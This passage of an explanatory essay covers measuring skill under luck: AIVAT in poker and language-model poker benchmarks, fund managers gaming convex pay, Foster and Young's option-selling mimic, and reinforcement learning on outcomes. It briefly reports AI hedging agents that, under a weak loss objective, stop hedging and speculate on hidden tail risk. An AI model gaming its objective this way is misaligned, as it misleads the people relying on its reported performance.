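Here z stands for each way the game could have ended with the same betting, public cards and opponent's cards, but different private cards for the known player. v(z) is the known player's winnings in that ending, and π(z) is the probability that the dealer would deal the cards and the known player would take the actions that lead to it.

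For each card or choice, the estimates are:

estimate before = Σₕ Σₐ π(h, a) u(h, a) / Σₕ π(h)

estimate after = Σₕ π(h, o) u(h, o) / Σₕ π(h, o)

In these formulas, h is each situation the known player could have been in at that point, a is each card or action that could have followed, o is the one that did, and u is the value function.

Burch and colleagues prove that each correction averages zero. The full probability of reaching a situation is π multiplied by the probability that the opponent makes the choices that lead to it. The opponent cannot see the known player's cards, so the opponent's probability is the same for every situation in the group and cancels out. Each card or action therefore occurs with the probability used to calculate the "estimate before", so the "estimate after" averages to the same number. This holds for any value function fixed in advance. The base value is also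 correct on average, so a player cannot raise their expected score by trying to exploit the method.

#### How much it saves

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
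|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with averaging over possible hands | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game, so its estimates were rough. In Leduc hold'em, a form of poker small enough to solve, a nearly perfect value function cut the standard deviation by 99.8 percent when the program played itself. The reduction was 75 percent against an opponent who called or raised at random, because the value function was based on sensible play by the opponent.

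### Matches against professionals

DeepStack, a program that Schmid helped develop, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in 2016. Its average winnings in chips were 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95 percent margin of error of 220. AIVAT gave an estimate of 486 with a margin of 40. Reaching that margin by counting chips would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

The correction also made it possible to compare DeepStack with individual opponents. Eleven of them finished the planned 3,000 hands, but the raw results would have left a margin of error of roughly 850 for each player. With AIVAT, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and the lead was statistically significant against ten.

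The correction can change who appears to have won. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands against professionals and lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. According to Kim and Sandholm, AIVAT gave a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Luck could easily account for the gap between the two results. Kim and Sandholm say that AIVAT showed Pluribus was superhuman. The corrected result narrowly passes a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, but a two-sided 95 percent interval would run from −1 to 97.

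### Testing language models at poker

People who evaluate language models pay for every hand, so reducing variance can save them money. GTO Wizard, a company that runs a poker training platform, lets researchers test their agents against its own program and uses AIVAT to reduce the variance of the results. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested language models on 5,000 hands each. Testing GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours.

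*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) states that 5,000 corrected hands are about as informative as 150,000 raw ones. At the same price per hand, 150,000 hands with GPT-5.4 would have cost about $57,000. Provost and colleagues claim only a tenfold saving, in line with the 2017 experiment. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) found that, across 15 runs, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 (range 24 to 86). That study shares two authors with *PokerSkill* and used hands played by *PokerSkill*'s agents, so it is not independent support for the larger figures. The saving depends on who is playing and how good the value function is.

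According to Li, Wang and Huang, the known strategy in these tests is the one GTO Wizard's program uses. AIVAT can therefore correct for the cards and the program's random choices, but not for any randomness in how the language model plays.

In the test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with a reported margin of 3. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, with a margin of 8.6. A player who folded every hand, giving up any chips already in the pot, lost 64.6. If the margins are standard errors, as the description suggests, the 4.4 gap between the two models is about half the standard error of the difference, so the test cannot show which model plays better.

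Li, Wang and Huang gave models a library of expert poker advice and reported that Claude Opus 4.6's losses fell to 8.0, with a margin of 2.9. They give the margin on the model's earlier result as 4.4, but the published margin was 8.6. The improvement is 2.4 standard errors if the smaller margin is right, which would be hard to attribute to luck, but 1.4 if the published one is, which luck could easily explain.

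A precise score may still not reflect some weaknesses. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not take advantage of predictable play. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random but would lose badly to anyone who noticed the pattern. They think language models are probably easy to exploit in this way.

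### Estimates tuned to the results

Kim and Sandholm showed how badly the method can fail if the evaluator fits the value function to the hands under review. They took the 10,000 published Pluribus hands and adjusted the estimated values to make the corrected scores vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By adjusting the values in other ways, Kim and Sandholm got results from the same hands that showed every player winning, and others that showed every player losing, with overwhelming statistical significance each time.

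The value function can improve during a test if it learns only from earlier hands. Li, Chen and Huang prove that the corrected scores remain right on average as long as the evaluator fixes the values for each hand before that hand begins. In their simulations of Leduc hold'em, updating the value function between hands recovered more than three-quarters of the variance reduction lost by starting with a poor model of the opponent.

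Kim and Sandholm also proposed giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. In their experiment, the standard error was 88 with no correction, 99 with the unweighted correction and 75 with the weighted one. They describe the drop from 99 to 75 as a 43 percent saving in hands, but the saving compared with no correction was about 27 percent. Weighting can introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to have better or worse results than the others, although Kim and Sandholm estimated that this bias was small.

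Without Pluribus's strategy, a reanalysis of its games could correct only for the luck of the cards. White and Bowling's version of this correction reduced the standard error only slightly, from 88 to 85. The original evaluation also used the strategy and reached 25, which suggests that most of its gain came from knowing how Pluribus chose its actions.

Even with correct scores, an evaluator can reach a wrong conclusion by letting the results determine when to stop. Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 agents that were as good as their opponents. An evaluator who checked an ordinary 95 percent interval after every hand, and stopped as soon as it excluded zero, would have declared a difference in 61 percent of cases. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed to remain valid however often the evaluator looks, avoids most of these errors. The practical version they tested still wrongly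 declared a difference in 10.4 percent of cases over 5,000 hands, about twice the intended rate. A stricter version made no such errors in the simulation, but its width depends on the largest possible win or loss, so reducing the variance shortened tests by a factor of only about 1.4.

### Markets, medicine and policy

Subtracting luck this way requires known chance probabilities and a value estimate fixed before the results. AIVAT's extra variance reduction also requires a known strategy, meaning the probability of each choice an agent could make. A developer can record how a trading program makes its random choices and can fix a value estimate in advance, but nobody knows the true probabilities of next month's share prices. A hospital can estimate the risk of a complication from past patients, but an error in that estimate biases the correction, as the wrong chance of winning did in the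 all-in example. Doctors also rarely choose treatments according to stated probabilities.

A partial correction may still help when an evaluator can estimate the probabilities well. Basketball coaches, for example, reacted to how lucky their opponents were at free throws. If opponents who normally make 75 percent of their free throws take 20 and make 18, they have scored three more points than expected. A coach who lost by one point could subtract those three points from the opponents' score and treat the game as a narrow win. This removes only one source of luck, and it works only if the opponents' usual accuracy is a good guide to that game.

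Because a market index does not have a known average of zero, subtracting it from a fund's return estimates how much better the fund did than the market, not how much the fund can be expected to earn. Subtracting the index once may also remove only part of the effect of market swings. If a fund tends to rise or fall by 1.5 percent when the market moves by 1 percent, a third of that effect remains in its score.

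Randomized experiments come closer to a card game, because the researchers know the probability that each person receives the treatment. In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, random assignment gives the treated and untreated groups the same expected blood pressure at the start, so any difference between the groups at that point is due to chance and averages zero over repeated assignments. Regression adjustment uses this difference as a control variate.

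For example, suppose the treated group's blood pressure happens to start 4 points higher than the untreated group's and finishes 5 points lower. If each extra point at the start predicts 0.7 extra points at the end, the adjusted effect is a reduction of 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.8 points. If starting and final blood pressure have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes 49 percent of the variance, so the trial needs only about half as many patients. Researchers usually estimate the 0.7-point figure from the same trial, which can slightly bias the result when there are few patients.

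The adjustment cannot remove luck that arises after the trial begins, such as an unrelated illness. Researchers must also adjust only for facts from before the treatment. If the drug works partly by causing weight loss, adjusting for final weight would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They should choose the adjustments before seeing the results, for the same reason that a poker evaluator should fix the value function in advance.

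Governments can sometimes use this method, for instance by introducing a job-training scheme in randomly chosen towns and adjusting for earlier unemployment. The method does not help evaluate a single national decision, such as whether to join a currency union, because the decision is not randomly assigned. An evaluator who compares the country with others does not know that the differences between them would average zero without the decision.

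## How rewarding results changes risk-taking

People who know they will be paid by results can choose how much those results depend on luck. Rewarding the top results encourages long shots, which usually fail but occasionally bring a very large gain. Judging people on a short record encourages gambles that nearly always make a small gain but occasionally cause a ruinous loss.

### Prizes for the best result

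Suppose each of ten employees chooses between a project that certainly earns 1 and a long shot that earns 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The long shot has an expected value of 0.75, so the sure project is better. But if the company pays a bonus only for results above 2, employees who want the bonus have to take the long shot. If all ten do, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent, so the company will almost always pay a bonus to someone who made the worse choice.

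A single prize for the highest result has the same effect. If all ten take the long shot and the company breaks ties by lot, each has a 10 percent chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to the sure project wins only if the other nine all fail, a 7.5 percent chance. So nobody gains by switching, although the ten projects together now earn 7.5 on average instead of 10.

In a longer contest, the incentive to take risks depends on who is ahead. Suppose a fund trails its rival by 5 percentage points at mid-year, and the gap will change by a random amount that averages zero. If the standard deviation of that change is 5 points, the fund has a 16 percent chance of overtaking. If its manager buys riskier shares and raises the standard deviation to 10 points, the chance rises to 31 percent. The leader has the opposite incentive, and can protect the lead by holding mostly the same shares as the rival.

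### Evidence from mutual funds

Mutual funds usually earn fees in proportion to the money they manage, so their reward depends on how investors respond to past returns. Suppose a fund grows by 30 percent if it beats the market by 10 points, stays the same size if it matches the market, and shrinks by 5 percent if it trails by 10 points. A fund that takes an even gamble between beating and trailing the market then grows by 12.5 percent on average, even though its expected return is the same as if it had matched the market. Economists call such a reward convex, because good results add more than equally bad results take away.

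Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more in the rest of the year than funds that were ahead. In strategy+business, the economists describe a 12-year period and report that the pattern was much stronger in its last few years. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how investors moved their money in response to performance between 1982 and 1992. They compared funds' shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds had changed their riskiness in the directions that these flows rewarded. Holdings are more direct evidence of a manager's choice than returns, which can also become more volatile because the market does.

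Later research has not settled how general the pattern is. Estimating a fund's volatility from six monthly returns gives a standard error of about 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent when using the roughly 125 daily returns in half a year. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), which used daily data, found that funds leading at the end of June reduced their risk relative to funds in the middle. That fits the idea that leaders protect their position, but the paper also cites a 2001 study by Busse that found no evidence of increased risk-taking.

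The theory does not always predict that losers will gamble. Basak describes a model with limits on short selling (betting that a price will fall) in which mid-year winners choose more volatile portfolios than losers. If a contest can produce either pattern, comparing the two groups' risk is a weak test of whether managers were competing for a prize.

A change in the reward gives better evidence of its effect. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, but not afterwards, poor performers took more risk toward the end of the year. It also reports that managers shifted risk less when investors' response to performance became less convex. We would expect this pattern if the shape of the reward had caused the risk-taking, although other things also changed in the industry over those years.

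### Training a model for its best attempt

Developers sometimes reward an AI system for the best of several attempts on purpose. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Max@k extends this to graded scores by taking the average of the highest score among k attempts. In the earlier example, the sure project has a max@k of 1 however many attempts the developer makes. The long shot's max@k is 0.75 with one attempt, 1.31 with two and 2.83 with ten. It becomes the better choice once the developer can make two attempts and discard the worse one without penalty.

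Scientific discovery can work this way, because one great solution is useful even if thousands of attempts fail. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a language model on a single problem at a time, with 25,600 attempts per problem. For each starting point, they maximized

log(average of e^(β × reward))

where β sets how strongly high rewards count. When β is close to zero, this ranks options almost by their average reward. In the example of the two projects, it favours the long shot once β exceeds about 0.26. On one programming task for graphics chips, the trained model wrote code that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

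By contrast, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning on ideas for AI experiments. In one task, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best result in each round showed no clear upward trend. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not prove that the objective caused the different results. Favouring high scores too strongly can also cause problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made early training unstable, and *CURIO* (2026) warns that it may reduce exploration of promising ideas that still score badly.

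Training for the best attempt can make a single attempt less reliable. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained two small models, both now old, on mathematics problems:

| Model | Training objective | Correct with 1 attempt | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
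| Llama3.1-8B | pass@8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss comes from conflict between problems rather than a preference for risk. When an answer is simply right or wrong, raising the chance of a right answer to a given problem improves both measures. But pass@k training weights each problem by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 10 percent of the time gets 61 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. If learning the hard problem makes the model worse at easier ones, its single-attempt accuracy can fall. When scores are graded, however, max@k does reward variation itself, as the long-shot example shows.

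Rewarding the best attempt therefore suits tasks where failures do little harm and a reliable checker can find the best attempt before anyone uses it. Barakat and colleagues note that many systems lack such a checker, or the time and money for repeated attempts. Stock picking is unsuitable for a different reason, which is that an investor has to choose a portfolio before seeing the returns. Suppose a model proposes eight portfolios whose returns are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the eight will average about 14 points, so max@8 would score them higher than portfolios that reliably gain 5.

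### Steady gains and a rare loss

Suppose a strategy gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per round. Yet a manager who uses it for 50 rounds has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of gaining 50 without a loss. A skilled manager who earns 0.5 per round on average, with a standard deviation of 1, will gain about 25 over the same 50 rounds and have many losing rounds.

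More careful averaging cannot reveal a loss that has not happened. The 50 gains are identical, so an evaluator who estimates the noise from the record will conclude that there is none. An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule will be more cautious. Suppose the evaluator initially thought the manager was equally likely to be using this dangerous strategy or a safe one that always gains 1. After 50 gains, the probability that the manager is using the dangerous strategy is 0.605 / (0.605 + 1), or 38 percent.

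Financial options make such records easy to produce. A put option pays its owner if a price falls below an agreed level. The seller collects a fee at the start and owes nothing if the price stays above that level. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, credit Andrew Lo with an early example, a fund that repeatedly sells options against a fall of more than about 7 percent in the US share market. They also cite research in which many hedge funds' returns resembled those from selling such options, though this does not prove that the managers meant to deceive.

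### A fund manager with no skill

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can copy the returns of a skilled one for years without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. Suppose the manager has $100 million in safe bonds and wants to appear to earn 10 percent more than the bonds:

1. The manager sells 110 million options, each of which pays $1 if a share index falls below a certain level within a short period.
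2. The manager chooses the level so that each option sells for 9.09 cents. The sales bring in $10 million, and the fund now holds $110 million.
3. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the $110 million. If not, it pays out everything it has.

The chance of ruin is at most 9.09 percent, because on average the index rises faster than the bonds and the option's price therefore at least covers its expected payout. The fund survives each year with a probability of at least 1/1.1. It can report ten such years in a row with a probability of at least (1/1.1)¹⁰, or 38.6 percent. More generally, if the manager wants to multiply the fund's normal value by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, the chance of success is at least

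1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

Foster and Young also compare what the two managers earn. Many hedge funds charge 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of its excess returns. Over ten years, a skilled manager who earns the extra 10 percent collects more than $80 million from a fund that starts with $100 million. The mimic expects to collect more than $40 million while adding nothing. The mimic's fund is smaller on average, so relative to the returns they deliver, the mimic earns at least as much as the skilled manager. This holds for any contract based on returns under which the manager never has to pay money back.

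#### Why changing the contract does not solve it

A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous highest value. The mimic's fund grows every year until it collapses, so it meets this condition every year until then.

If the bonus is postponed until the end of the ten years, a mimic whose fund collapses gets no bonus. But if the fund survives, it will have grown so much that the bonus is about $43 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the chance of collapse. The fund has a 38.6 percent chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $17 million. Annual management fees add about $24 million on average, so the mimic still expects to collect about $41 million.

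Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not deter mimics either. A mimic's own stake earns the same on average as safe bonds, so a mimic who cares only about the average has no reason to stay away. Real people dislike the risk of losing everything, but Foster and Young point out that a mimic can spread that risk by running several funds with independent bets.

Making managers put up a deposit against losses does not screen out mimics alone, because any deposit large enough to keep them out also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose the deposit is $100, and investors take it if the fund collapses within a year. A skilled manager could have gained an extra $10 by investing that $100 privately, so will accept the contract only if the fee exceeds $10. A mimic earns the fee with probability 10/11 and loses the deposit with probability 1/11, so also gains on average only if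 the fee exceeds $10.

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, extends the warning to clawback, in which investors recover bonuses they have already paid. It concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers, and that postponed bonuses and clawback will not end the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. The proof shows how unskilled managers could mimic skilled ones, but it doesn't estimate how many do. A manager who sincerely believes in a dangerous strategy produces the same record as a dishonest one.

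### A manipulation-proof measure

Popular performance measures, such as the Sharpe ratio, are also open to manipulation. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, characterize a measure that managers cannot inflate just by trading without better information. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's past returns. For annual returns, it is

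score = ln(average of xₜ^(1 − ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

where xₜ is the fund's growth in year t divided by the growth of a safe asset, and ρ, which must be above 1 here, sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. Suppose a fund beats the safe asset by 10 percent in nine years and falls 50 percent behind it in the tenth. Its average excess return is 4 percent a year. With ρ = 3, the score is −6.7 percent, because a large loss counts far more than several small gains.

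If the bad year has not happened yet, the same fund scores +9.5 percent, so the measure can still make a short record look too good. It resists manipulation in the sense that a manager without special information cannot expect to raise the score by taking hidden risks, because possible losses count so heavily. A total loss would give a score of minus infinity. No employer can impose an infinite penalty, so a manager paid a bonus for a high score may still prefer to gamble.

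### What a record without failures proves

Suppose an evaluator has seen n independent trials and no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at the usual 95 percent standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Fifty rounds without a loss therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. The strategy that gains 1 or loses 200 breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 201, or about 0.5 percent. An evaluator would need about 600 gains in a row to conclude from the record alone that the strategy makes money. A developer who tests an AI agent on 300 tasks without a destructive error has shown only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, 10,000 tasks would produce about 100 destructive errors.

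Even these figures apply only if future conditions resemble those of the trials. Six hundred gains during one calm market period provide little evidence about results in a crash.

#### Near misses

A near miss, in which chance helps to avert a failure, can be evidence of danger. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, even if the statistical risk has not changed. In their second experiment, they gave two groups data on past failures and added a paragraph about near misses for only one group. This design separates the effect of hearing about near misses from the effect of knowing the failure rate.

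A lucky escape can be a reason to raise the estimated risk. Suppose engineers have data on 100 launches, in one of which debris hit the spacecraft, and on ten comparable impacts, one of which caused a disaster. They estimate the risk of disaster per launch at 1 percent × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. On the next launch, debris hits the spacecraft but does no serious harm. The estimated chance of an impact rises to 2 in 101, while the estimated chance that an impact causes a disaster falls only to 1 in 11. The estimated risk of disaster per launch is now about 0.18 percent, nearly double, even though the mission succeeded.

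A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included hurricanes and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did.

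Records that list only success or failure omit this evidence. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that a space programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure. Organizations can collect better records. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched when staff were reporting few near misses.

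### Charging for risk before the loss

Postponed pay works best when a hidden loss is likely to surface before the payment. The strategy with a 1 percent chance of disaster per round has a 60 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds, but only a 5 percent chance of surviving 300. No practical delay is long enough for a risk that appears once in a generation. Clawback is also limited to what the manager was paid, which may be a tiny fraction of the loss.

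An employer can instead charge the manager for a risk when the manager takes it. The expected loss in that strategy is 0.01 × 200 = 2 per round. If the employer subtracts 2 from every result before calculating the bonus, and does not count the loss again if it happens, a gain of 1 becomes −1 and the strategy stops paying from the first round. This form of ex ante scoring depends on a good estimate of the risk. An employer who thought the chance of disaster was 0.4 percent would charge only 0.8, and the strategy would still seem to earn 0.2. Capping the loss a manager may risk does not require estimating a probability, but it also forbids some good bets.

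Stress tests help to find the exposure. An evaluator takes the manager's actual positions and calculates what they would lose if, for example, share prices fell by 20 percent in a day. This would reveal the total loss that the mimic's options could cause. But a manager who knows the test in advance could sell options that pay out only after a fall of 25 percent. An evaluator should therefore vary the scenarios and look for the smallest shock that would ruin the fund. Neither method works if the manager can hide positions, and Foster and Young warn that mimics can disguise theirs.

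### AI agents that hedge options

Developers of AI agents can build a penalty for large losses into the training objective. They often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. CVaR at 95 percent averages the worst 5 percent of results, and CVaR at 50 percent averages the worse half.

*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers trained agents in a simulated share market to protect the seller of an option against losses. The table compares the agents with delta hedging, the standard method, which adjusts the number of shares held each day according to how sensitive the option's price is to the share price. The option's initial price was 3.16.

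| Results the agent was trained on | Average extra profit | Correlation with standard positions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

Agents trained on the worst 50 percent or more mostly gave up hedging and speculated. They made large average profits but were exposed to extreme losses. Each agent trained on 400,000 simulated price histories, which included rare losses, but the objective gave those losses too little weight compared with the gains. Training on the worst 15 percent or less prevented the speculation but reduced average profit.

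This behaviour depends on the market and the set-up. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) tested another hedging system for the same kind of speculation and found none. But counting how often an agent loses money is not a reliable check. In *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026), one learned method had the fewest losing results in six of eight comparisons, but simpler methods sometimes had smaller losses in the worst cases.

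Tests on real prices show smaller benefits. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) reports that an agent trained on real US market data reduced losses in the worst cases by 3.1 percent compared with delta hedging. These losses were 8.9 percent smaller in volatile falling markets but 7 to 10 percent larger in rising ones. The evidence comes from a single historical test, so even the overall gain may not recur.

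A stricter objective also leaves less data to learn from. In a batch of 1,000 simulated histories, the worst 5 percent contains 50 results, but the worst 0.1 percent contains only one. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes fitting a statistical model to the large losses observed and using it to estimate more extreme ones. The estimate is reliable only if the most extreme losses follow the same pattern as the large ones.

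## When reinforcement learning on outcomes learns judgment and when it learns luck

Training an AI system on outcomes rewards some bad choices that turned out well and penalizes some good ones that turned out badly. The system may still learn good judgment, because training can use far more results than a human career provides, and those errors may cancel out. Whether they do depends on how the training algorithm uses the results and where the results come from.

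### Why luck can average out

Let π(a) be the probability that a policy takes action a, and Q(a) the average reward that follows. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(a) × Q(a) over all actions. To raise it, the algorithm needs the gradient, written ∇, which gives the change in expected reward for each small adjustment to the policy's settings:

∇(expected reward) = Σ ∇π(a) × Q(a) = Σ π(a) × ∇ln π(a) × Q(a)

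The last form is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. It takes an action a, observes the reward r and calculates ∇ln π(a) × r. Luck distorts each estimate, but the average of r for action a is Q(a), so the estimate is unbiased. Such methods are called policy gradients.

In the two bets from the beginning, A wins 100 with probability 0.8, B wins 100 with probability 0.3, and each otherwise loses 100. Suppose the policy chooses each half the time and has one setting, the log odds of choosing A. The estimate is then +50 after a win with A or a loss with B, and −50 otherwise. A quarter of attempts push the policy toward the worse bet, but the average estimate is +25, which favours A. Over 100 independent attempts, the standard error is about 4, so the average will almost certainly favour A.

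The algorithm can also subtract a baseline, b, from every reward. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(a) × ∇ln π(a) × b = b × ∇(Σ π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

The baseline is therefore a control variate, like the corrections used in poker. Suppose both bets also paid a fixed 1,000 for taking part. The average estimate would still be +25, but its standard deviation would rise from 43 to 507, and the algorithm would need about 140 times as many attempts for the same precision. Subtracting the policy's average reward of 1,010 brings the standard deviation back to 43. The reward left after subtraction is an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation.

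### Learning to forecast from single events

Forecasting shows that this can work outside games. Developers often reward a forecasting model with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

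The first term is smallest when q equals p, and the second is luck that no forecaster can avoid. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance. A forecast of 90 percent scores better than a forecast of 70 percent whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. But its average score is worse, 0.25 against 0.21, because it scores so badly the other three times.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a language model with this reward on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched for its own evidence among material published before each question's cut-off date. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, also reports better calibration and accuracy after training on resolved events. *Advancing Event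 Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an improvement of 5 to 10 percent of the Brier score in two earlier studies.

Luck can still decide whether a small training run succeeds. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated its effect using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version based the model's reward on the correct answer. A second treated that answer as a probability and replaced it with a random result, so that a 60 became 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the format. Levy ran the random version twice with different draws. One run produced a model closer to the one trained on correct answers, and the other produced a model closer to the one rewarded only for format.

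Levy rewarded forecasts for matching an event's current market price instead of its outcome. If the price equals the true probability, this pushes the model in the same direction on average as rewarding outcomes would, because the luck term p × (1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. It also removes the noise from chance outcomes, but if a price is wrong, the model learns the error. A small model trained this way on 512 heavily traded questions came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that is now old. This shows that the small model learned to estimate prices, not that it could forecast events better than the market.

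### Copying successful attempts

A simpler way to learn from results is to copy the attempts that went well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that this can fail even with unlimited data. They studied models such as Decision Transformer, which learn from past records to predict the action someone took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. The user then asks for a high reward, and the model takes the action that usually came before one.

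In their example, a sure option always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so it loses 6 the other half. A second gamble never pays exactly 1. Suppose the records contain 100 attempts at each. Of the 150 attempts that earned 1, 100 took the sure option and 50 took the first gamble. A model asked to earn 1 copies these proportions, gambles a third of the time and earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

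A larger set of records would have the same proportions, so the model would make the same mistake. The error comes from leaving out the 50 gambles that lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached it reveals nothing about how chance events fell. A high reward fails this condition, but a high average reward for a way of behaving meets it. Their method, ESPER, works in three steps:

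1. It sorts past attempts into groups by behaviour, and adjusts the groups until knowing an attempt's group does not help a second model predict chance events.
2. It calculates the average reward in each group.
3. It trains the policy to predict actions from the situation and that average, instead of from the reward of the single attempt.

In the example, the attempts at the gamble form a group with an average of −2.5, so a model asked for an average of 1 takes the sure option. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81 percent of games, compared with 57 percent for Decision Transformer and 70 percent for a method that learns the value of each action. Giving the reward-based model 20 times as much data did not improve its results. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its grouping step can be unstable.

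Developers of language models often use a related method, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Each round multiplies an option's share of the attempts by its success rate, so repeated rounds favour whatever succeeds most often. In the gambling example this would help, because the gamble's share would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth. But if attempts were split evenly between the earlier strategy that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 200, and one that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 1, 50 rounds would give the ruinous strategy 99 percent of the attempts, because the method selects attempts by whether they gained and ignores how much the failures lost.

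The reasoning in copied examples can be flawed too. Xiao and colleagues trained a trading model partly on its own correct predictions. To construct earlier training examples, they rated each stock each day, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", based on its returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days. The model then learned from written arguments that supported those ratings. If a surprise had moved the price, the argument would make the move look predictable from the news on the day of the rating. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single realized outcome can also produce reasoning that rationalizes the result.

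### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

An algorithm can use every result, successes and failures alike, and still learn the wrong thing if its estimate of the gradient is biased. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found such a bias in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason. They compared it with two others:

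- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) makes several attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.
- GRPO compares each reward with the average of the whole group, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

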